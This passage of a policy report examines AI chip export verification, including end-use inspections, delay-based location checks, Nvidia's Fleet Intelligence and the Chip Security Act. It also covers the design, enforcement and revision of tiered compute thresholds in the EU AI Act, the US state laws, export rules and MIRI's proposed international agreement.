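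Even a complete registry would show only where a chip is supposed to be. A smuggler has no reason to update it, so officials need a way to check it against the actual chips.

### Inspections abroad

BIS visits foreign buyers to carry out end-use checks. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after delivery. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, not only chips. Officers posted to American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them.

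BIS had only 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), or one for about every 135 checks made that year. By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted money for 65, according to congressional testimony by BIS head Kessler (2026). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the cost of these extra officers and 290 new special agents at $151.9 million. At the 2025 rate per officer, 65 officers could make about 8,800 checks a year.

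An inspector with a list of serial numbers doesn't have to examine every chip. If 10% of a data centre's chips were missing, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were missing, the chance would fall to 26%. A successful inspection proves that the sampled chips were there that day, but the owner could move them the following week.

On-site inspections are expensive, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026) recommends them mainly for high-risk exports. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake. BIS could also accredit private auditors to inspect sites, although no accreditation system exists yet.

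Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some AI chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted to China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method doesn't help with the thousands of shipments that raise no suspicion.

### How a delay check works

Delay-based location verification uses the time a message takes to reach a chip and return. A check has four steps:

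1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret cryptographic key and sends a reply.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so:

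maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes and waits in queues.

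IAPS illustrates this with a landmark in Osaka and real measurements of internet delays. A message from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so a chip with that delay must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 kilometres. That area includes all of Japan and much of China, so the result would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove smuggling.

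Some connections are too slow to help locate a chip. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356-millisecond reply could come from up to 35,600 kilometres away, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

### Telling one country from another

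Delay checks can typically place a chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and how close the landmarks are. The table shows the fastest replies a regulator would need near some borders, assuming the landmark is next to the chip.

| Expected location | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Round trip must be shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 millisecond |
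| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 milliseconds |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 milliseconds |

A few landmarks would be enough for all of South America because it is far from China and Russia, but parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe would need one for each major city. IAPS estimates that a few dozen could cover the world if the only aim was to show that chips were outside restricted countries. It also estimates that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. CSET, however, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

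Satellite positioning is much more precise than delay checks. GPS can locate a device to within about three metres in good conditions, but its signals are easy to fake and often don't reach chips inside a data centre. Delay checks are harder to fake and probably need no new hardware.

Regulators can make a delay check stricter by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A 10-millisecond reply would then show only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, instead of 1,000. No connection can carry signals faster than light, but many more honest owners would fail to prove where their chips were. After informal tests, IAPS suggests this could happen in more than half of cases.

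Delay checks therefore suit export controls better than cluster thresholds. They can often show that a chip is outside China, but a regulator looking for an unregistered cluster would need to locate chips to within a few kilometres.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025. A program that customers install on their servers sends data about the chips to an online service run by Nvidia. The software was originally optional, and Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) still presented it as a way for customers to monitor and optimise their GPUs.

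Nvidia became stricter in November. It first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gives companies a strong reason to enrol. On November 30 Nvidia extended the requirement to all companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds".

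TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were twice as fast as an H100, they would make up about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute in late 2025. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips after delivery but has not announced penalties for customers who refuse to cooperate.

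Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The number of chips covered measures how widely customers have installed the software, not how often it detects diversion.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an independent demonstration of delay checks on Nvidia H100s. The demonstration shows that the method can work on an existing chip, but not how a worldwide system would perform if some owners tried to deceive it. CSET recommends letting companies test different methods before BIS decides whether to require a particular one.

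### The Chip Security Act

American law does not yet generally require exporters of AI chips to verify where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would change that. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad.

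The mechanism could be a delay check or a periodic audit or inventory. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice, so owners might know when to expect an inspector. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

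In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for the last 50 years, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law. But Congress had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote. If the act becomes law that month and keeps its one-year deadline, the requirement will start by December 2027.

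### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Nvidia now requires some customers to use tracking software, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible but doesn't show whether it works against a dishonest owner.

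Security is a more serious concern. A feature that let an outsider disable a chip could also let an attacker disable it, and Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware". Supporters reply that a delay check only needs the chip to answer a message. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents the law from being read as requiring them, so a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily.

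How much privacy customers lose depends on the system. A basic delay check reveals a chip's identity and approximate location, but not the customer's data or model. Nvidia's software also collects information about chip, memory and power use, which a cloud company might not want its supplier to have. CSET proposes that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. For data centres that stay off the internet for security reasons, CAIS Action Fund mentions on-site audits as an option.

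Foreign customers may still dislike buying chips that report to an American system. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether the bill's measures would preserve global trust in American technology. IAPS argues that the measures could help trade, because a government that can check individual chips has less need to restrict sales to entire countries. For a Malaysian data centre that now needs a licence for every shipment, easier licensing could be worth more than the lost privacy, but the bill doesn't promise this in return.

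Tracking would give China's government a security argument for its existing limits on imports of American chips, and Nvidia could lose some licensed sales in China as a result. Losing those sales would be a weak objection to checks on chips in other countries, because those checks are meant to keep the chips out of China.

The number of enforcement staff may be the tightest constraint. CSET expects delay checks to help mainly by producing leads, but Kessler told Congress that BIS officials already had more cases and leads than they could handle. If a million chips were in the system and 1% failed a check each year for innocent reasons, BIS would get 10,000 false alarms a year, more than the number of inspections 65 officers could make at their 2025 pace. One visit could clear many chips at the same site, but BIS would still need a way to choose which alarms to pursue.

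A delay check should deter a well-known company that fears being caught, and probably many smaller smugglers. A foreign government with enough money and expertise might defeat it. IAPS thinks the system would still raise such a government's costs and sometimes expose its mistakes.

### Chips already sold

The House committee's version of the bill covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country after the requirement takes effect. The owner of a chip already installed abroad could keep it without any check. The requirement would apply if the owner later sold the chip to another foreign company, but someone selling it illegally would be unlikely to comply.

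Software updates could bring some older chips into the system. Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. But TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the two newer generations. Updates also depend on the owner's cooperation, so they won't bring in chips that smugglers have already taken to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. At 40% utilisation, even 290,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in ten days if one developer controlled them all.

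The gap will last as long as owners find the old chips worth running. If a chip stays useful for five years, one sold just before a December 2027 deadline could operate unchecked until late 2032. The old chips would matter less as newer ones came into use. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, the chips in use at the deadline would make up only about 6% of the total four years later. But they could still do as much computing as before, so they would remain a problem for enforcing a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations.

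When few owners take part in location checks, investigators can learn little from a chip's failure to reply. If nearly all registered chips replied regularly, investigators could concentrate on the ones that didn't, although some of those would be broken, offline or in storage.

### Who uses the chip, and for what

Avellar treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU would pass the same location check in both cases.

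Who uses the chips matters more now that US export controls cover rented computing power. A data centre could prove that all its chips were in Malaysia and still break the rules by renting too many to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of helping to divert chips, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even a perfect count would show only that the chips were in place, so investigators would need customer records to find out who was using them.

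Customer records don't reliably show what the chips are doing either. The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory access and power, but Ansari thinks a dishonest owner could tamper with them too easily. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If they started in January 2027, regulators could not rely on it until between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

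## Designing tiered thresholds and revising them

Under a single threshold, a small increase in compute can subject a developer to all of a law's duties at once. Tiered thresholds increase the duties in two or more steps. Their designers have to decide what to measure at each threshold and how to revise the thresholds as developers learn to do more with less compute.

### Tiers in laws and export rules

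The European rules have two compute thresholds, a factor of 100 apart. Developers of general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, have duties on documentation and copyright. Duties on systemic risk begin above 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose largest training runs grew fourfold a year would take a little over three years to get from the first threshold to the second.

The American state laws use two thresholds, one for the compute used to train a model and one for the company's revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue therefore has no duties under these laws if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Because the laws have no tier below 10^26 operations, the states get no information from them about smaller models.

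The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, combined tiers of countries with tiers of quantity. Lennart Heim explained in ChinaTalk that the United States and 18 allies would have had unrestricted access to chips, while China and other arms-embargoed countries would have received none. Exporters to the rest of the world had three routes:

- They could send a customer up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents with a presumption of approval, as long as they notified BIS.
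- They could get licences for larger shipments until the destination country reached a cap of about 50,000 H100s. All exporters shared the cap, so early orders would have left less for later ones.
- Large data-centre operators could apply for approved status. They would have had to account for their chips twice a year, accept inspections and protect the parameters of the models they stored.

In March 2026 the Trump administration considered tiers based only on quantity. Licensing would have depended on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire, according to an analysis from Fudan University, which dates the first press reports to March 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through a simplified process, while larger orders would have needed advance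 approval and a licence. Buyers of 200,000 or more chips would also have had to invest in American data centres and might have had to accept inspections. Freifeld reported for Reuters that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would also have needed their governments to give assurances to the United States.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official said the discussions had been preliminary. The remote access rule that BIS issued in November has a single quantity threshold, equal to 758 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that BIS expects about 100 extra licence applications a year. That is few for an agency to review, but the rule lists no factors for deciding them.

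| Design | Lower line | Upper line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| State laws | 10^26 operations | The same, plus $500 million in annual revenue | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York and Illinois |
| AI Diffusion Rule, middle group of countries | About 1,700 H100-equivalents per customer | About 50,000 H100s per country | Never enforced; formally rescinded |
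| March 2026 draft | 1,000 GB300 chips | 200,000 GB300 chips | Withdrawn |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Proposal only |

### MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI, the institute behind Rahman's study of distributed training, has also published a full draft of a tiered prohibition, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would run it.

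| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report the code, data and expected compute in advance; get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; use only approved techniques |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Register it within 120 days and keep it in a monitored facility |

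Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore have to be registered.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous one. They consider it much worse to set the compute limit too high than too low, so they put it below the level where they expect danger from current methods. This gap also leaves some room for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit.

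Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed that amount by accident. The limit on further training addresses models that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. The agreement can't stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from making large improvements.

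The cluster threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise that takes into account what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to locate, and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. They accept that the technical body might later have to lower the threshold to eight.

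They concede that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections could expose sensitive information. A government could use the monitoring for authoritarian purposes, although they consider uncontrolled development a greater authoritarian risk too. They also saw no political will for the agreement in 2025.

Whether the agreement is worth these drawbacks depends mainly on how likely catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. A government that thought the risk was tiny would have little reason to forbid models smaller than ones already in public use.

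The draft also lets the technical body permit training above 10^24 FLOP for self-driving cars, medicine and other uses it considers safe. With these exceptions, the ban would block fewer useful applications, but inspectors would have to confirm that a large run permitted for self-driving cars really was for that purpose.

Arms-control treaties provide precedents for numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for argument than a ban on "large" tests would have. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had not covered underground tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues mention using numerical thresholds to register chips in stages, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would match the work to inspectors'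 capacity, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

### Bunching below a threshold

When a duty starts at an exact number, some of those it would affect stay just below it. Economists call this bunching. Suppose the duties above a compute threshold cost a developer $5 million, and each extra 1% of compute adds $1 million to the model's expected profit. A developer planning a run 3% above the threshold would gain $3 million from the extra compute but spend $5 million on the duties, so it would cut the run back. A developer planning a run 8% above the threshold would gain $8 million, so it would go ahead. The regulator would see several runs at or just below the threshold and almost none in the 5% above it.

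Many French labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. They estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at about 3.4% of GDP in their main calculation, where wages could not fully adjust, and at 1.3% with fully flexible wages.

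The duties in the state AI laws are probably a much smaller share of a frontier developer's costs, so bunching should be limited to runs very close to the threshold. It would also be hard to detect, because there are too few models near 10^26 operations to show a pattern, whereas France has thousands of firms near 50 employees. A cluster of reported totals just below the threshold could also mean that developers were understating their compute. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below the export limits, which is a clearer example of bunching in AI.

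A legislator could reduce bunching by increasing duties gradually with compute. In the example above, suppose the law charged $500,000 for each 1% of compute above the line instead of $5 million at the line. Every extra 1% would still leave the developer $500,000 better off, so it would have no reason to shrink the run. Fees and the number of required safety tests could increase gradually. Other duties, such as notifying the regulator, can't be phased in because a developer either does them or doesn't.

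Duties that increase gradually with compute are also harder to check. Independent estimates of the compute used in the same training run differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. Under a sharp threshold, that error matters only for models near the threshold, but under a sliding scale it changes what every covered developer must do. A few widely spaced thresholds are therefore easier to enforce, even though they cause some developers to bunch just below them.

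The regulator could borrow from the EU's rule on lead shot near wetlands and presume that a run near a threshold has crossed it unless the developer's records show otherwise. If the presumption began at 80% of the threshold, a developer just below the threshold would have to keep good records but would not have the full duties. This would make false reports riskier without making it unlawful to keep a run just below the threshold and report it honestly.

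### Testing whether two lines fit together

A rule that registers large clusters can support a rule on large training runs only if the unregistered clusters are too small for those runs. The test is how long the largest unregistered cluster would take to reach the training threshold:

time = training threshold ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

For the 16 H100s in MIRI's proposal, running at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers:

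16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

Scher and colleagues make the same calculation with 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed, and 50% utilisation. They find that 10^22 FLOP would take 7.3 days and 10^24 would take two years. The table applies both sets of assumptions to their proposal and to a cluster of 750 H100s, which is just under the trigger in the November 2026 export rule.

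| Cluster | Training line | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 10^22 FLOP (MIRI, monitored) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 16 H100s | 10^23 FLOP (MIRI, limit on further training) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI, prohibited) | 5 years | 2 years |
| 750 H100s | 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 13 months | 5 months |
| 750 H100s | 10^26 FLOP (American states) | 11 years | 4 years |

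Interpreting these times requires an estimate of how long an evader would be willing to train. Rahman estimated that the longest worthwhile run would be about 4.5 months at current growth rates, and about 740 days under a treaty that sharply slowed progress. By that measure, the export trigger fits the American threshold easily and also fits the European one, though only narrowly if the developer uses 8-bit numbers.

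Under the first set of assumptions, MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s fits the prohibition at 10^24 FLOP well. Under the second set it only just fits, because the run would need almost exactly 740 days. A site limit on memory, like the one Rahman proposed, would add some margin.

Clusters small enough to go unregistered can still exceed the agreement's lower compute limits. Someone with 16 unregistered H100s could exceed the monitoring threshold in less than three weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this because they expect small models to be harmless. The limit on further training is a more serious problem, because the same owner could break it within six months by improving a powerful model already in circulation. Even under the milder assumptions, governments could prevent this with a hardware rule alone only by registering clusters of about four H100s, which are far smaller than inspectors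 can reliably find. This part of the ban would therefore depend on whistleblowers and investigators.

The test can also show that a tier is too wide. If a GB300 has about the same TPP as Nvidia's B200, 1,000 chips, the bottom of the March 2026 draft's licence tier, would take about three and a half years to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, while 200,000 chips, the top of the tier, would take less than a week. Both orders would have gone through the same basic licensing process, although BIS could have attached different conditions to each.

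Even a hardware threshold that closely matches a training-compute threshold can fail if a developer combines several small clusters or trains with shorter numbers. Because TPP adjusts for bit length, a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both, but performs twice as many operations at 8 bits. If developers learn to train well with 4-bit numbers, the same hardware threshold will allow larger training runs.

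### How a fixed line drifts

Even if nobody cheats, a fixed threshold gradually covers the wrong models. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is g, a capability that takes an amount of compute C today will take this much after t years:

C ÷ g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it drops tenfold in about two years, compared with about seven months if it falls by a factor of 60 each year. The table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

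| Years from now | Compute needed at 3 times a year | Compute needed at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The high estimate is hard to believe over three years, because it would let 16 H100s reproduce today's frontier capability in less than a day. But a regulator can't assume steady progress at the lower rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another advance that large could make a threshold obsolete with little warning.

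Hardware thresholds become outdated for the same reason. To keep the same control over capability, MIRI's cluster threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years at the low rate, or about eight months at the high rate. Scher and colleagues say that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

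This is why their agreement also restricts research into better training methods, a policy they call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Barnett thinks governments would need a restriction like this to restrain AI for more than a few months. But ideas are much harder to track than chips, and Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. He also warns that restrictions on people would matter much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

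As training becomes more efficient, models below a fixed compute threshold can gain dangerous capabilities, while growth in computing power puts more models above it. MIRI's *Summary* puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in 2025. Heim made a similar point about export controls in ChinaTalk, saying that a limit meant for data-centre chips could eventually cover a powerful Apple computer because chips improve exponentially and ordinary processors are gaining AI functions. A fixed threshold can therefore miss models it was meant to catch and still cover more than the regulator's staff can handle.

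Inference adds to the problem because it can raise a model's performance after training. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both the European and American thresholds. Developers can also connect a model to software tools and a lasting memory, which let it complete tasks it could not do alone.

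### Objections to compute thresholds

Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that compute thresholds work against developers' incentives. Compute is a cost, so companies try to use less of it even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. He contrasted this with American banking law, which regulates banks more strictly as their capital grows. Banks want to grow, so they have less reason to stay below a threshold.

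Ball's main example, from 2024, was an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters, a year after GPT-4's release. The comparison shows rapid progress, but it doesn't show how much less training compute Cohere used. Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, and developers often train small models on a lot of data.

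His stronger argument is that a regulator has two poor choices as the technology improves. If it keeps raising the threshold to follow the largest models, smaller developers soon reach the old level of danger without oversight. If it leaves the threshold where it is, rules meant for a few companies eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would use compute thresholds only to require reporting from frontier developers. For other risks, he prefers existing law, technical standards and better safety testing.

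The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the link between compute and danger. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds do not account for what people do with a model after training.

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter. This addresses much of this objection when the filter selects too many models, because later tests will clear the harmless ones. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody will test it. Ansari reports that even sympathetic researchers such as Pistillo want regulators to add capability tests and monitoring after release.

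Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a threshold to filter models, testing every new one for dangerous capabilities would require thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models that could not plausibly be dangerous. Start-ups would find this hardest to afford. The article recommends testing models above a threshold that rises slowly. If the largest new models turn out to be safe, the regulator can raise the threshold again.

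That reply relies on the assumption that new dangers appear first in the largest models. The assumption is reasonable, but smaller models later acquire the same abilities. Transformer leaves open whether regulators should lower thresholds in the long run as this happens. The answer depends on what the threshold is for. A regulator should raise the threshold as the largest models grow if it wants early warning of new capabilities, but it has to lower the threshold if it wants to prevent access to a known capability.

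Ball's dilemma is therefore less serious for a reporting law than for a prohibition. California could raise its threshold and still learn about the most advanced models. A treaty that banned a dangerous capability would have to keep lowering its threshold as smaller training runs became able to produce that capability, until the people it covered were too numerous and too hard to find.

### Scheduled and automatic revision

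Regular reviews are the simplest remedy for drift. California already requires an annual review of its definitions, but the legislature would still have to change the number. In Europe, Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. The new American export rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add to the list of five countries with a special licence requirement, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

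MIRI's agreement has the fastest procedure. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the training limits or the cluster threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The parties would also hold a wider review every three years.

Thirty days is quick enough, since even at the highest estimate, efficiency improves by only about 40% in a month. The likely obstacle is political, because the United States and China would each have a veto on the Executive Council. A country that expected to benefit from the old limit could restore it by refusing to agree.

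The treaty could avoid the veto with an automatic formula, such as one that lowers its prohibition line every year by the estimated gain in efficiency. But after one year, a line of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 under the low estimate and 1.7 × 10^22 under the high one, so a run of 10^23 FLOP would be lawful only under the low estimate. Somebody would have to choose the estimate each year, and the parties would probably fight over that choice instead.

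Tiers can help provide better evidence, which would make either method more credible. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and use the results to adjust the limits. If models at 5 × 10^23 began to show abilities that had previously needed 5 × 10^24, the regulator would know that the upper limit was out of date. The lower European tier is less useful for this because it requires documents but no tests of dangerous capabilities.

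### Lines that follow the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold is a fixed share of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the share were one-tenth and the largest run used 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP. This approach would keep the number of covered developers fairly stable, and the legislature would not have to choose a new figure each year.

A developer needs to know the threshold before it starts training, though, and leading companies often keep secret how much compute they use. The regulator would have to collect those figures and publish an exact threshold in advance, perhaps once a year. Otherwise, one company's unannounced training run could change another company's legal duties.

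The larger drawback, which Ball identified, is that a threshold that rises with the largest training runs can stop covering models as capable as those it first covered. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 would rise to 6.4 × 10^26 after three years. If efficiency also improved threefold a year, the compute needed for the original capability would fall to about 3.7 × 10^23, about 1,700 times below the new threshold.

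A legislature could set two compute thresholds. The upper one would rise as the most advanced models used more compute, and would trigger tests for new dangers. The lower one would fall as less compute was needed to produce a danger that those tests had already found. Each threshold would have a clear purpose, and the regulator could introduce the lower one only after it had evidence of a specific danger. The regulator would still have to abandon the lower threshold once ordinary computers could reach it.

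### Tests of capability

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, he asked whether regulators should look at a model's risks instead of its cost and compute. A capability trigger would do this by imposing duties on any model that tests show can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. It would cover a small model made dangerous by excellent algorithms and exempt a large but harmless one.

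The test has to come after at least some training, so a developer can't use it to find out in advance whether a planned run is lawful. This is acceptable for a reporting law, because the developer can test the model before release, but it is much riskier for a ban. Barnett notes that a model may need between 10,000 and 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that the most capable open models are only about one terabyte. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can copy it to a few hard drives, and no inspector can verify that every copy is gone.

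Transformer reports that versions of SB 1047 combined the two approaches by covering models above a compute line and others with similar capabilities. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge" but considers it justified in a fast-moving industry. The compute line makes it clear to most developers whether they are covered, and the capability clause lets the regulator cover an efficient model below the line. But a small developer might not know whether its model was "similar" to a frontier model without paying for the tests the threshold was meant to spare it.

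Regulators could also impose duties on inference. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use finished models, and found that commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. A provider could check the identity of customers who use a great deal of inference compute, for example. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. People who fine-tune a published model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Duties on inference would therefore work best for models that companies offer as an online service. They would also affect the privacy of many more people than duties on training do.

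### Rules on companies instead of models

A company-based rule applies to everything a developer does once the company reaches a certain size. The state laws already do this in part with their $500 million revenue test. A legislature could go further and drop the compute test, so that a large developer would have to manage the risks of all its models, however it built them, and could no longer use distillation or longer reasoning to escape the rule.

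Company triggers are also easier to verify. Auditors already check revenue, whereas the developer may hold the only records of a training run. The French evidence weakens Ball's claim that firms don't usually try to stay small. Employees, like compute, are a cost, and French firms employed fewer people to avoid the duties. Firms have less reason to bunch below a revenue threshold. A company that earned a 30% profit on sales would lose $3 million by turning away $10 million of business, which could easily exceed the cost of an audit.

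But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it sells anything, and a large retailer with a small AI team could face duties that make little sense. Spending on AI development would be a better trigger because it covers both staff and compute and begins before the first sale. Companies would have a reason to record AI costs under other headings, so the law would have to define carefully which costs count.

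Company triggers can't entirely replace thresholds on models. A regulator with a list of large companies still has to choose which of their models to test, and training compute remains an easy way to do that. A prohibition would also have to cover new companies and secret government projects from their first large training run, when they may have no revenue or published accounts.
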